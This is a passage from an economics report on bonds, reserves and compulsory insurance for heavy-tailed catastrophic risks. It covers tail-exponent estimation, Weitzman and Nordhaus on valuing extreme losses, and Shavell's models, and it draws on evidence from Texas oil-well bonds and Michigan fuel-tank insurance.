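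Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, studied attacks and failures that hit many organisations at once. They used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020–2024 and found more than 150 events with at least two victims each. An event ten times as large was five to seven times less likely, a tail exponent of about 0.7–0.85. Extrapolating from this, they expect an event 100 times larger than any in those five years about once every 206 years, at a cost of $100–250 billion.

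Henderson and colleagues measured size by the number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year, because insurance payments stop at the policy limit and conceal the full loss. Victim counts are reasonable as a rough ranking, since all four known billion-dollar events in the period were among the ten with the most victims. But the researchers accept that two events with the same number of victims may differ tenfold in cost. If large events also cost more per victim, the tail of the dollar losses is heavier than 0.7–0.85 implies. And a 206-year estimate from five years of claims depends almost entirely on the assumption that the curve continues in a straight line.

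Chen and Wang collect exponents for many other kinds of loss, and Klar (2023), in *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions*, examines a set of Danish fire claims:

| Losses | Where the figures come from | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | Seismic theory | 0.6–1.5 |
| Cost of fighting wildfires | Alberta, Canada | about 0.85 |
| Marine insurance claims | A French insurer | about 0.9 |
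| Banks' operational losses | Eight lines of business, collected by the Basel Committee | 0.7–1.2 |
| Fire insurance claims | A reinsurance broker in Belgium | about 1 |
| Fire insurance claims | 2,167 claims in Denmark | 1.1–1.8 |

Chen and Wang were looking for examples of infinite-mean models, so their list leans towards heavy tails. The margins of error are also wide. The estimated tail index was below 1 in six of the eight lines of banking business, but the difference was statistically significant in only two.

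The estimated tail exponent α for windstorm losses depends heavily on which losses are included. Chen and Wang's list gives about 0.7, from a well-known set of 40 losses, and earlier statistical tests had found no evidence against a Pareto distribution. Klar's method gives 0.79 for the full set, 1.26 for the 15 largest losses and 2.89 for the ten largest. These values should be roughly equal if the losses follow a Pareto distribution, so Klar concludes that the losses probably don't. A modest bond would cover nearly everything if α were 2.89, but almost no bond would if it were 0.79. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) concedes that nobody can be certain that any real dataset came from an infinite-mean process.

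### Setting the limit from a short record

A regulator could estimate α from past accidents and use it to choose the C that leaves an acceptable uncovered share, but the estimate may rest on few losses. The most common estimate, the Hill estimator, uses only the largest losses. The statistician divides each of these by the smallest of them, averages the logarithms of the ratios and divides 1 by that average. Chen and Wang suggest using roughly the largest 1–5% of the data, which is at most five accidents from a record of 100.

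Even a regulator with 20 usable losses would learn little about α. The standard error of the estimate is roughly α divided by the square root of the number of losses, so if the true α is 1.1, the regulator could easily get an estimate anywhere from 0.6 to 1.6. A $2 billion bond would leave 10% of the expected loss uncovered if α were 1.6, but if α were 0.6, the expected loss would be infinite unless a maximum loss were set. To tell 1.1 from 1.2 with reasonable confidence, the regulator would need data from nearly 500 large accidents.

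A simple average of past losses is worse, because it will usually be too low. With α = 1.1, each accident has a 3.7% chance of costing more than $2 billion, so there is a 47% chance that none of 20 accidents will. In that case, a regulator would have seen a $2 billion bond cover every loss and would have no direct evidence of the two-thirds of the expected loss that lies above $2 billion.

The industry may also have changed since the losses were recorded. Wheatley and colleagues found that the pattern of nuclear losses shifted around 1980, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. The median loss among events over $20 million fell from $283 million to $77 million, perhaps partly because operators began to report more small events. The number of events per reactor was also falling, but the tail became much heavier. Someone who followed only the typical accident would have concluded that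 nuclear power was becoming safer, and would have had little reason to ask for a larger bond before Chernobyl or Fukushima.

Safety analysis can get around the lack of data because it lets engineers study accidents that have never happened. Wheatley and colleagues report that its practitioners defend the method as sound but say most studies cover only normal operation or failures that begin inside the plant. That defence is fair, but it doesn't help a regulator much, because the omitted causes can produce the largest losses. Fukushima, for example, began with an earthquake and a tsunami. A regulator can choose a limit on other grounds, such as what firms can afford or what a particular scenario would cost, but can't use the accident record to calculate how much of the risk that limit leaves out.

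### Putting a value on the losses above the limit

To decide how much care is worthwhile, or whether to allow an activity at all, a government has to value losses above C as well as below it. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that the standard method of valuing losses fails for the worst risks.

His argument works even if it doesn't start from heavy-tailed losses. Suppose future consumption growth follows a bell curve, on which extremes are very rare, but nobody knows how wide the curve is. Economists must estimate the width from limited observations, and the true width may be greater than their estimate. Once they average over all the widths consistent with the data, the chance of an extreme outcome falls only as a power of its size, as in a Pareto distribution. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number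 makes it as thin as the bell curve's.

Weitzman then makes the common assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are, with no upper limit as their consumption approaches zero. As outcomes get worse, the value of an extra dollar rises faster than the probability of those outcomes falls. The expected value of an extra dollar in the future is therefore infinite, and society should be willing to give up almost anything today to secure it.

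Weitzman does not take the infinity literally. He removes it by setting a minimum level of consumption, which depends on how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. His "dismal theorem" shows that as this amount rises without limit, so does the value of the extra dollar. If society values its survival at 100 times yearly consumption per person, roughly the usual figure for an individual life, an analyst has to include outcomes in which people lose up to 99% of their consumption. At 1,000 times, the limit is 99.9%. Nobody knows which number is right, and the result of the cost-benefit analysis may depend mostly on it. Other ways of removing the infinity, such as ruling out losses above some maximum, require an equally arbitrary number.

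The theorem becomes relevant when the possible losses above C include the collapse of a whole economy or the end of civilisation. Weitzman exempts risks that affect only a small part of society's wealth, such as a $100 billion accident in a large economy. A government can value the $95 billion that the firm doesn't pay at roughly $95 billion. Heavy tails still make the expected total depend on the assumed maximum, as the nuclear estimates showed, but the value of each dollar is not in doubt.

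Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies that Weitzman's result requires extreme assumptions about preferences as well as fat tails. He shows with a simple model that the same heavy-tailed distribution can give a finite or an infinite answer, depending on how strongly people dislike risk. He then considers an asteroid that might destroy all consumption on Earth and that $10 trillion would deflect. On Weitzman's assumption about preferences, society should pay the $10 trillion even if the probability of impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Real societies accept tiny chances of disaster when the cost of removing them is ruinous, so Nordhaus prefers to treat the loss of everything as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

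He also looked at past collapses in consumption and found their tail too thin to produce the dismal result. This evidence is weaker than the asteroid example, because the worst outcomes that concern Weitzman are by definition absent from economic history. A later paper, *Testing the dismal theorem*, estimated the tail exponent of the damage from carbon emissions in three climate-economy models. The results from two models did not support the theorem, and those from the third supported it when the distant future carried heavy weight.

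Nordhaus's other objection, which bears more directly on bonds, is that a policy should be judged by how much it changes the outcome. An enormous expected loss may be irrelevant to a decision that can't affect it. If no available policy could stop the largest asteroids, they should not influence the choice of policy, however terrible they are. The value of a bond is likewise the harm that the firm's extra care prevents, so a bond that leaves the worst accidents exactly as likely as before adds no value by preventing them.

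This reply works only for precautions that do not affect extreme accidents. If extra care lowers the chance of every accident by 10%, it also removes 10% of the expected loss above C, and that benefit is as hard to value as the loss itself. Nordhaus's point about preferences is therefore stronger. A government can reasonably put a very large but finite value on avoiding a civilisation-ending accident, use that value to compare precautions, and check whether its decision changes when it multiplies the value by ten.

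## Do a bond, a reserve and an insurance policy deter equally well?

A bond, a reserve and an insurance policy may all pay out the same $1 billion, but they affect a firm's behaviour differently. Shavell (2005) compares a minimum asset requirement with a rule that lets people make up the required amount with liability insurance. His model describes individuals who differ in their assets and in what they would gain from the regulated activity. The regulator can see their assets but not their gains or how careful they are. Most of the reasoning also applies to firms.

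### Why the best asset requirement is below the full harm

In Shavell's model, an asset requirement determines which firms may take part but makes none of them more careful. Excluding the firms with the fewest assets helps most, because they take the least care and ignore the largest part of the harm. But the requirement also excludes a few of these firms whose projects are valuable enough to benefit society even with poor care.

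A firm that would gain g from an activity and can lose at most y goes ahead if g is more than x + p(x)y, where x is what it spends on care and p(x) is the probability of an accident. Society benefits only if g is more than x + p(x)h, where h is the harm an accident causes. The requirement helps society when it stops firms whose gains lie between these two amounts, but hurts it when it stops firms whose gains exceed both. Shavell proves that some requirement is worthwhile if the average gain from the activity is below the expected harm when nobody takes care, E(g) < p(0)h. In the earlier example, that expected harm is 2% of $100 billion, or $2 billion a year.

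The requirement should still be lower than h, because a firm that can pay for nearly all the harm takes close to the best level of care. In the worked example, a firm with $90 billion at stake spends $289 million a year on care, and its activity costs society only about $0.6 million a year more than it would with the best care. If its project would earn $500 million a year, barring the firm would give up a net benefit of about $100 million a year to avoid that $0.6 million. A firm with $5 billion at stake, however, takes no care and costs society $2 billion a year, which is more than the project would earn.

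The best requirement between these points depends on how many good projects belong to poorer firms, which a regulator will rarely know, and on how easily firms can raise money. Shavell notes that a firm just short of the requirement may raise capital instead of giving up, so the requirement excludes fewer good projects and can be stricter. If raising capital cost nothing, the regulator could require firms to hold enough to cover the full harm. A firm that raises capital also has more to lose, so in that case the requirement does make it more careful.

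### What compulsory insurance changes

Suppose someone with $100,000 of assets has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person expects to pay $1,000. If the law requires a $500,000 policy, a fair premium is $5,000. The person must now pay five times that expected amount up front, and so will take part only if the gain is more than $5,000.

How insurance affects care depends on whether the insurer can observe precautions. An uninsured person who lowers the chance of harm from 1% to 0.9% saves $100. If the person has the policy and the insurer observes the same precaution, it can cut the premium by $500. The person also saves about $95 because $95,000 is still at stake.

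The algebra is short. Let c be the cover and π = p(x)c the fair premium. The firm pays for care, pays the premium, and loses whatever it has left if an accident exceeds its cover and assets together. Its expected cost is

x + π + p(x)(y − π) = x + p(x)(y − π + c).

If the law requires remaining assets plus insurance cover to reach z, the firm minimises x + p(x)z. It behaves as if it owned z, although most of the money belongs to the insurer. In this case, Shavell proves that the best insurance requirement always does better than the best asset requirement. The insurance requirement also excludes fewer firms. If the law required the full $100 billion in the worked example, the fair premium would be about $100 million a year, so a firm would need about $100 million to take part instead of $100 billion. A firm that can borrow against its future profits might need less.

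When the insurer cannot observe care, the premium does not reward it, and paying the premium leaves the firm with less to lose. In another of Shavell's examples, a person with $200,000 faces a possible liability of $1 million and pays $30,000 for a $500,000 policy. An accident would bankrupt this person either way, but with the policy the person would lose only the remaining $170,000 instead of $200,000.

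The next table applies both cases to the $10 billion firm from the worked example, assuming the law requires it to have $50 billion in assets and cover combined.

| Rule | Premium | Spending on care | Yearly chance of accident | Total expected cost to the firm | Care plus society's expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | none | $69 million | 1% | $169 million | $1,069 million |
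| Insurer observes care | $80 million | $230 million | 0.2% | $330 million | $430 million |
| Insurer cannot observe care | $422 million | $65 million | 1.04% | $587 million | $1,109 million |

If the insurer does not observe the firm's care, insurance makes this firm slightly less careful but more than triples what the activity costs it. The earlier project, which earns $250 million a year but costs society more than that, would stop whether or not the insurer observes care. Shavell had already pointed out in 1986 that insurance could have this combined effect of reducing care and making the activity more expensive for the firm.

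Shavell also constructs a case in which the asset requirement is better. Some people own 20 and others 50, an accident does 100 of harm, and a precaution costing 2.49 cuts its chance from 15% to 10%. Someone with 50 at stake takes the precaution because it reduces their expected loss by 2.50. If the law also requires this person to buy enough cover to bring the total to about 87, the premium reduces their stake to roughly 46. The precaution then saves them only 2.32, so they don't take it. Shavell chose the numbers to make the precaution barely worthwhile without the insurance. The example proves that insurance can be worse than an asset requirement when insurers can't observe precautions, but it isn't evidence that the loss of deterrence through the premium is usually large.

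A bigger danger arises when accidents vary in size, because the firm no longer pays for those within its cover. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, with α = 1.1 and a minimum loss of $100 million, a firm with $5 billion and no insurance expects to lose $424 million per accident. If it buys a policy that pays the first $2 billion, and the insurer can't observe its precautions, its expected loss falls to about $87 million even before counting the premium, which cuts its financial incentive to prevent accidents by about four-fifths.

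Making the insurer pay last can prevent this. In *Mandatory Residual Tort Liability Insurance and Compensation Reserves*, Seshimo (2024) proposes compulsory insurance that pays only after the company has used up its own assets. In the example, the firm would still bear the first $5 billion, so the whole $424 million would remain at stake. Seshimo argues that companies would respond by raising equity until their reserves covered the largest liability they anticipate. That may work for a bounded risk, but a heavy-tailed risk has no obvious largest liability, and a company may be unable to raise anything close to the losses it could cause.

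### When care limits the damage

Shavell assumes that care makes an accident less likely. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, rework his model to assume instead that the chance of an accident is fixed and care reduces the harm. A firm then takes either the best precautions or none, as in the earlier containment example.

This makes a lenient asset requirement much more harmful. The containment system in that example cost $50 million a year, reduced the harm from $100 billion to $4 billion, and was worth buying only for a firm with at least $9 billion. A regulator who saw that an accident at a well-run firm would do $4 billion of harm and followed Shavell's advice would set the requirement below $4 billion. Firms with assets between that amount and $9 billion would then meet the requirement without installing the system.

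Kim and Koh show that the best requirement may be the full $9 billion, which shuts out every firm that would not take care. That is true when the expected harm without care, here $1 billion a year, is at least as large as the average gain of the firms near the threshold that want to take part. Shavell could always justify admitting firms slightly below the threshold because they behaved almost as well as those above it, but in Kim and Koh's model they behave as badly as firms with nothing.

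Kim and Koh nevertheless rank the instruments as Shavell does. In their model, letting firms meet the requirement with insurance never makes society worse off, and the requirement should then be at least as strict as it would be without insurance. A high requirement excludes fewer good projects when firms can insure, because a firm could meet a $9 billion requirement by paying a $90 million premium.

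This result depends on an unusual kind of policy in Kim and Koh's proofs, which pays a fixed sum after any accident, so a firm that has limited the harm keeps what is left over. Liability insurers normally pay only the claim. Suppose a firm with $1 billion must have $10 billion in assets and insurance combined, and buys about $9 billion of ordinary cover from an insurer who cannot see whether it has containment. If the firm installs the system, the insurer pays the whole $4 billion claim after an accident. The firm has spent $50 million to reduce its own expected losses by only about $9 million a year. A firm with $10 billion of its own would buy the system. The ranking can therefore reverse for the same reason as in Shavell's model, because the saving goes to an insurer who can't see the precaution and doesn't reward the firm for it, whereas under an asset requirement the firm keeps the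 saving.

### What an insurer does, and where its interest ends

How well insurance deters therefore depends on what the insurer knows about the firm. An insurer can charge careless firms more, inspect them, make cover conditional on particular precautions, or refuse to insure them. Refusal is the most powerful of these where insurance is compulsory, because a firm that no insurer will accept has to close, but it achieves nothing if a less demanding insurer takes the firm on.

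An insurer can enforce a policy condition by refusing to pay when the firm has broken it, but then victims lose the cover too. If the law makes the insurer pay anyway and recover the money from the firm, victims stay protected, but the threat of recovery does little to deter a firm that the accident would bankrupt.

An insurer will spend only as much on inspection as it expects to save in claims. If a policy has a $2 billion limit and the chance of a $100 billion accident is 1% each year, the expected claim is $20 million a year. The insurer would not spend more than that on inspection, even if doing so removed the danger entirely and prevented $1 billion a year of expected harm. An insurer that has passed most of the risk to a reinsurer gains even less from inspecting, unless the reinsurer rewards it for doing so.

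The insurer also has reason to concentrate on the accidents that cause less of the total harm. In the heavy-tailed example with a $2 billion limit, accidents that exceed the limit cause about 74% of the harm to society but only about 21% of the insurer's payments. An insurer trying to reduce its claims would start with the accidents within the limit, which account for the other 79% of payments. How much this reduces the risk of catastrophe depends on the measures the insurer chooses.

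| Measure | Does the insurer gain? | Does it reduce losses above the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Training or maintenance that prevents accidents of every size | Yes | Yes, in the same proportion |
| Sprinklers or spill barriers that shrink every accident | Yes | Yes |
| Guards against minor accidents that have causes of their own | Yes | No |
| An evacuation plan that matters only in the worst accidents | No | Yes |
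| Exclusions, or lawyers who contest claims | Yes | No, and they prevent no harm of any size |

An insurer can therefore reduce catastrophic risk without a stake in the catastrophe, provided that large accidents begin the same way as small ones. A refinery fire that sprinklers put out might otherwise have become a disaster. If the worst accidents have separate causes, such as an earthquake or sabotage, the insurer's efforts to prevent everyday losses do very little to reduce that risk. We can learn how often insurers find the useful precautions only from accident records, not from theory.

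### Insurers that cannot pay

An insurer can also be judgment-proof. Suppose an insurer with $1 billion of capital sells $5 billion of cover against a 1% annual risk. The fair premium is $50 million a year, but the insurer can lose only about $1 billion, so it profits on average at any premium above roughly $10 million. If it charges $10 million, the insured firm pays a fifth of the fair premium and receives a correspondingly weak signal about the danger. If the accident happens, the victims can collect only about $1 billion of the $5 billion in cover.

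Competition can make this worse, because the insurer with the least to lose can offer the lowest price. Regulators respond by requiring insurers to hold capital, but these requirements work best when claims arrive independently. One event that hits many clients at once, as in the cyber losses described earlier, can exhaust capital that would have easily covered the same number of separate claims.

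Captives have a different weakness, because they affect a firm in the same way as a reserve. If a firm puts $2 billion into a captive, which then insures it for $2 billion, the firm still loses its own money when it causes harm, so it keeps the incentive to take care that an ordinary policy might weaken. But the premium only moves from one part of the business to another, and the captive has no independent reason to inspect its owner, insist on a precaution or refuse cover.

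A captive may not even be a secure reserve. If it lends the $2 billion back to its parent, its main asset is a debt owed by the company whose failure it is supposed to cover. A regulator can forbid such loans or require the captive to buy reinsurance. If a mandate is meant to have someone independent examine the danger, there is a good case for barring captives, whether the firm drills for oil or develops AI. A mutual is less vulnerable to this objection, because the other members pay for a careless member's losses and so have a reason to supervise it.

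### Borrowing that keeps assets from victims

Assets counted toward a requirement may also be gone by the time victims sue. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2005) begins with New York taxis in the 1990s, when taxi and livery accidents rose by 41%. Most cabs carried minimal insurance. Each had a medallion, the city's licence to operate, worth about $275,000, but owners had often borrowed so much against it that victims could collect almost nothing. Some owners also split large fleets into companies with two or three medallions each. A jury awarded one man $3.2 million for permanent injuries, but he settled for $132,000.

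Che and Spier explain the borrowing with an example. An owner needs to borrow $300 for a medallion, which will bring in another $200. An accident has a one-in-ten chance of happening and would do $1,000 of harm. If the lender has first claim on the medallion, the loan is safe and carries no interest. After an accident, the lender takes the medallion and the victims get the $200. The owner keeps the $200 nine times out of ten, or $180 on average. If victims rank ahead of the lender, the lender gets nothing after an accident, so it charges about $333 if no accident happens. The owner then keeps $167 nine times out of ten, or $150 on average. Giving the lender first claim therefore moves an average of $30 from the victims to the owner.

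The safe loan also gives the owner more reason to drive carefully, because an accident costs the owner $200 instead of $167. Interest payments reduce the owner's stake in the same way as an insurance premium does. But the owner can choose to borrow more. An owner who borrows $500 against the medallion and the coming revenue can buy the medallion, keep $200 and lose nothing further in an accident, while victims get nothing.

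Selling or mortgaging assets keeps their value from victims only if the cash leaves the company. Che and Spier cite the legal scholar Schwarcz's objection that the firm merely exchanges the asset for money that victims can take. But the firm can spend that money on dividends, share buybacks or higher salaries, and individual owners can put it into property that bankruptcy law protects, such as a home.

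Ranking all lenders behind victims would stop the excessive borrowing, but it would raise interest rates and weaken the owner's incentives. Che and Spier therefore recommend that lenders keep first claim only up to a set amount, here perhaps $300, and rank behind the victims for anything above it.

A cash bond deals with the same problem without changing the order in which creditors are paid. If the taxi owner must deposit $100 with the city before driving, an owner who borrows $500 can pocket only $100. If there is an accident, the owner loses the deposit, and no lender can seize it first. An asset requirement is much easier to evade, because a medallion worth $300 looks the same whether or not a lender has a claim on it. The regulator would have to subtract the owner's debts from the assets and keep checking after the first inspection.

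Even a deposit can fail to deter, because the owner could sell the right to get the $100 back. A buyer would pay about $90 for it, since nine times out of ten there is no accident. The victims' money would be safe, but the owner would again have nothing to lose. A regulator who wants deterrence as well as compensation has to forbid such sales or rely on the buyer to supervise the owner. Similarly, a surety bears the loss itself if the company has been stripped of its assets, because its right to recover from the company is then worthless. It can protect itself by demanding collateral first, which puts the owner's money back at risk.

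Insurance still works fairly well against this kind of evasion. A company stripped of its assets must still pay the premium before it can operate, and if the insurer observes its precautions, the premium alone gives the company a reason to take them.

### Can a deposit screen out people who take rare, large risks?

Firms also differ in how much danger they are willing to create. A regulator might hope that only safe firms would agree to post a deposit they could forfeit or to wait years for their profits. The most precise work on whether this screening succeeds concerns fund managers, some of whom are skilled while others earn steady profits by accepting a small chance of ruin.

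Noe and Young (2012), in *The Limits to Compensation in the Financial Sector*, describe a trader who manages a $500 million fund and earns 20% of any amount by which he beats the stock market. He puts the fund into a market index and sells options that require it to hand over all its shares if the index falls below a certain level, which has a 5% chance of happening each year. He uses the money from the options to buy 5% more shares. In 19 years out of 20 he beats the market by 5% and collects about $5 million. In the other year the fund is wiped out and he loses his job, but he keeps his earlier bonuses.

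A manager's record gives investors little help in judging his skill. To produce an extra 8% a year, a manager without skill must take about an 8% chance of ruin each year. Noe and Young calculate that an investor who initially gave a manager even odds of being skilled would need to see about 38 years of such returns without a failure to be 95% sure that he was.

Deferring the first trader's pay barely changes what he expects to earn, so it gives him no reason to stop taking the risk. If he receives a single bonus after five years, he has a 77% chance of lasting that long, and by then his fund is 28% ahead of the market. His bonus is 5.6% of the fund, compared with 1% a year under annual payment. Allowing for the chance of ruin, he expects about 4.3% of the fund over the five years under either arrangement.

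Foster and Young prove a general version of this in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (2010). No payment scheme based only on past returns can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones, and the unskilled can capture a substantial share of the fees even when the scheme postpones payment, claws back bonuses or imposes penalties. In *The Hedge Fund Game* (2008), Young and Foster found that making managers invest their own money in the fund doesn't fully solve the problem either. Noe and Young interpret the 2010 proof as leaving only one effective remedy, severe personal penalties, which employers usually cannot impose.

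A deposit large enough to deter the reckless trader may also drive out an honest, skilled manager, even though the trader is much more likely to lose it. The trader has a 95% chance of gaining $5 million, so he would stop if he stood to lose more than $95 million in the other 5% of cases. An honest manager who can beat the market by 5% would have to put up the same $95 million. If the deposit earned only the market return, he would give up the extra $4.75 million a year he could have made by investing the money himself, which is nearly his whole bonus.

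Deposits still have an advantage over bonuses for preventing rare disasters. Suppose diligence costs a bank's risk manager £10,000 a year in effort and removes a 1% chance of collapse. A bonus for each year without a collapse would have to be £1 million to make the effort worthwhile, and the bank would pay it almost every year even to a manager who did nothing. A £1 million deposit that the manager forfeits after a collapse creates the same incentive without that expense, but few employees have £1 million to deposit.

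These results apply only partly to a factory or a pipeline. A clean record is just as uninformative there, since a plant with a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe has a 90% chance of going ten years without one. But its operator cannot change the risk overnight by trading options, and an honest operator may have no unusually profitable use for the deposit. The proof also assumes the person setting the terms sees only results. *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* makes an exception for managers whose positions and strategies are transparent, and an inspector who can test a plant's valves and alarms has equivalent information before anything goes wrong.

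## Did accidents fall where financial security was required?

In June 2001, Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas producer in the state to post a bond, replacing a partial requirement from 1991. Producers had to comply when they next renewed their yearly licences, between March 2002 and February 2003. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used state records to find out which firms then left the industry and whether environmental damage fell.

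The bonds were small compared with the cost of cleaning up. Under the Texas Natural Resources Code's *Blanket Bond* (2026) provision, a producer can cover all its wells with a single bond of $25,000 if it has up to ten wells, $50,000 if it has 11 to 99, and $250,000 if it has 100 or more. When a well stops producing, the owner has to plug it, or it may leak into groundwater and the air. Plugging typically costs $20,000 to $180,000 a well, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. A producer with ten wells could therefore owe between $200,000 and $1.8 million and have a bond of only $25,000. Ho found in *Managing Environmental Liability* that in 11 of 13 states the required bonds would not cover the cost of plugging an average orphan well, one whose operator is gone and never plugged it.

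But $25,000 was a lot of money for many Texas producers. According to Boomhower's online appendix, a fifth of the 8,235 producers active before the rule had revenue of less than about $26,600 a year.

### Which producers left

The table gives the estimated share of producers that left the industry each year, among those already producing before 1997. The years run from March to February, so the bonds took effect during 2002. The revenue bands are approximate.

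| Producers by size | Yearly revenue | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002 | Left in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | under $27,000 | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | $27,000–$86,000 | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Third fifth | $86,000–$251,000 | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | $251,000–$1 million | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | over $1 million | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

After adjusting for oil prices, Boomhower estimates that the bond raised the exit rate by 5 to 7 percentage points that year, from a base of about 10%. A comparison with producers in neighbouring Louisiana gives an increase of 7.5 points. Producers could not delay the bond by renewing later, because the Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates the industry, had assigned their renewal months. Exit then fell below its earlier level in 2003, so the bond may have caused some producers to leave only slightly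 sooner than they otherwise would have.

Many of the wells kept producing under new operators. In the year the bond requirement took effect, 15.6% of the leases held by the smallest three-fifths of producers changed operator, compared with 9% in adjacent years. Among their high-quality leases, the rate more than tripled, from 3.9% to 12.8%. Small producers' output fell by about 5% when they had to post the bond. Boomhower concludes that most of the production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. The production that stopped altogether was expensive, and the harm it did may have outweighed its value. If so, the bond also corrected the activity level, as the theory predicts.

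### What happened to the damage

Producers leaving the industry in Texas together abandoned about 16 unplugged wells a month before the rule and about three a month afterwards. The share of departing producers who left any orphan wells fell by 4.7 percentage points, from about 8%. A change in oil prices could explain part of such a fall, but it would have affected Louisiana too, and Boomhower's estimate is almost the same with Louisiana as a comparison.

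A producer can also avoid abandoning a well by selling it to someone who will abandon it later. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, find that low-revenue American wells are especially likely to pass to low-revenue firms, and that wells are less likely to be plugged after a transfer. In Texas, production mostly moved to larger firms, so such sales are less of a concern there, but some of the wells that small producers sold in 2002 may have become orphans many years later.

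An orphan well mainly reflects unpaid cleanup costs, so violations and accidents are better evidence of how much care producers took. Violations of the state's water-protection rules fell by about a quarter per lease across the industry, and by a third among the smallest 80% of producers. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69% per active drilling rig, or by 51% when Louisiana was used as a comparison.

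The blowout result is the study's most striking but also one of its least secure. Boomhower measures both blowouts and violations from June 2001, when the law passed, but no producer had to post a bond under it until the following March. Producers may have prepared early, or something else may have changed. Boomhower checked every other rule that the Railroad Commission introduced or amended in 2001 and 2002 and found them mostly procedural. But he could not match blowouts reliably to individual producers, so he could not tell whether the firms that the bond affected had fewer of them. A bond of $25,000 or $50,000 adds little to what a firm stands to lose in a serious blowout, so if the bond did cause the fall, it probably did so mainly by changing who was drilling.

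There is good evidence that violations fell partly because some drillers left the market. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the study, reports that the small drillers with the worst environmental records left, and that the private companies selling the cover set their prices partly by a driller's safety record. Before the law, small producers broke the water rules about three times as often per lease as the industry as a whole. If that was because of how they ran their wells, moving a lease from a typical small producer to a typical larger one would have cut violations sharply without either firm becoming more careful. The violations would have moved with the lease, however, if the wells themselves were the cause. Both may be true, since small producers did specialise in low-output wells. The published totals do not show how much of the fall came from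 the worst small producers leaving and how much from the others taking more care.

Bonds also become unpopular when they drive operators out of business. In June 2024 the federal government raised a minimum bond for drilling on its land from $25,000 to $500,000. The Petroleum Association of Wyoming said this could easily have put many of the state's small operators out of business, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming 'Future-Proofs' Oil And Gas Industry With Nation's First Bonding Pool* (2026). Wyoming has responded with a state-backed pool that helps them obtain bonds. But in Texas, a large part of the benefit of bonds seems to have come from the weakest operators leaving. A pool that keeps every operator in business would lose that part of the benefit unless it charged the dangerous ones more or turned them away.

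### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Underground fuel tanks provide better evidence about care. Federal rules from the late 1980s required most tank owners to have at least $1 million of cover for each leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a state fund of the kind described earlier, which charged every owner the same small fee. By the mid-1990s, claims had made the Michigan and Illinois funds insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance.

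Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003, using records of about 236,000 tanks. Owners in all three states had similar cover throughout, but after 1995 Michigan owners paid more for it if their tanks were dangerous. One large insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled one more than 35 years old. At its rates, a station that replaced three 25-year-old tanks a year early would save about $3,300 in premiums. Yin and colleagues estimated that bringing the work forward would cost about $2,700, so the premiums could make early replacement worthwhile.

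| Reported leaks per 100 sites per year | 1990–1994 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, all sites | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois, all sites | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana, all sites | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |
| Michigan, sites open throughout | 8.08 | 3.51 | 57% |
| Illinois, sites open throughout | 6.27 | 3.72 | 41% |
| Indiana, sites open throughout | 6.04 | 3.84 | 36% |

Leaks fell everywhere because federal standards were forcing owners to replace or upgrade old tanks, but Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's did. Yin and colleagues estimate that this difference amounted to more than 3,000 leaks avoided over eight years and about $400 million saved in clean-up costs.

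That total may be too high, because Michigan started with more leaks. If its rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.50 leaks per 100 sites. The actual rate was 2.56, so by this estimate the change prevented about 0.94 leaks per 100 sites each year, or roughly 2,000 over the eight years. This is still a large effect, and Michigan's higher starting point can't explain all of it, because its leak rate fell from well above Illinois's to slightly below.

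Yin and colleagues attribute about half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois to the closure of leakier sites and the other half to sites that stayed open throughout. Between 1990 and 2003, the share of sites in operation fell by 56 percentage points in Michigan and 57 in Illinois. But before 1995, the Michigan sites that later closed had 9.9 leaks a year per 100 active sites, compared with 5.9 at their Illinois counterparts.

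The sites that stayed open provide the strongest evidence in these studies that security can make a firm more careful. They were in business before and after the change, so the departure of worse firms cannot explain their improvement. Their owners also did what the premiums rewarded. The average number of tanks at these sites fell by 16% in Michigan and hardly changed in Illinois. The number of tanks more than 20 years old stayed about the same in Michigan and rose by 31% in Illinois. Yin and colleagues had no records of maintenance or equipment spending, so they could not measure how much other precautions contributed.

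Some of the gain may be temporary, because private insurance may have led owners to remove some tanks only a few years before federal law would have made them do so. Old tanks had to meet federal corrosion standards by the end of 1998, and many Illinois sites closed abruptly in 1999, while Michigan's closures came earlier. Early removal still helps, because a rusting tank could leak in the meantime.

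Owners might also have reported fewer leaks once a leak could raise their premiums by 10–20%. Yin and colleagues think this unlikely because an owner who hid a leak risked losing cover and being fined $11,000 a day, and inspectors would probably find the contamination when the tank was removed. This argument is fairly convincing for sites that owners hope to sell, but less so for sites that are nearly worthless.

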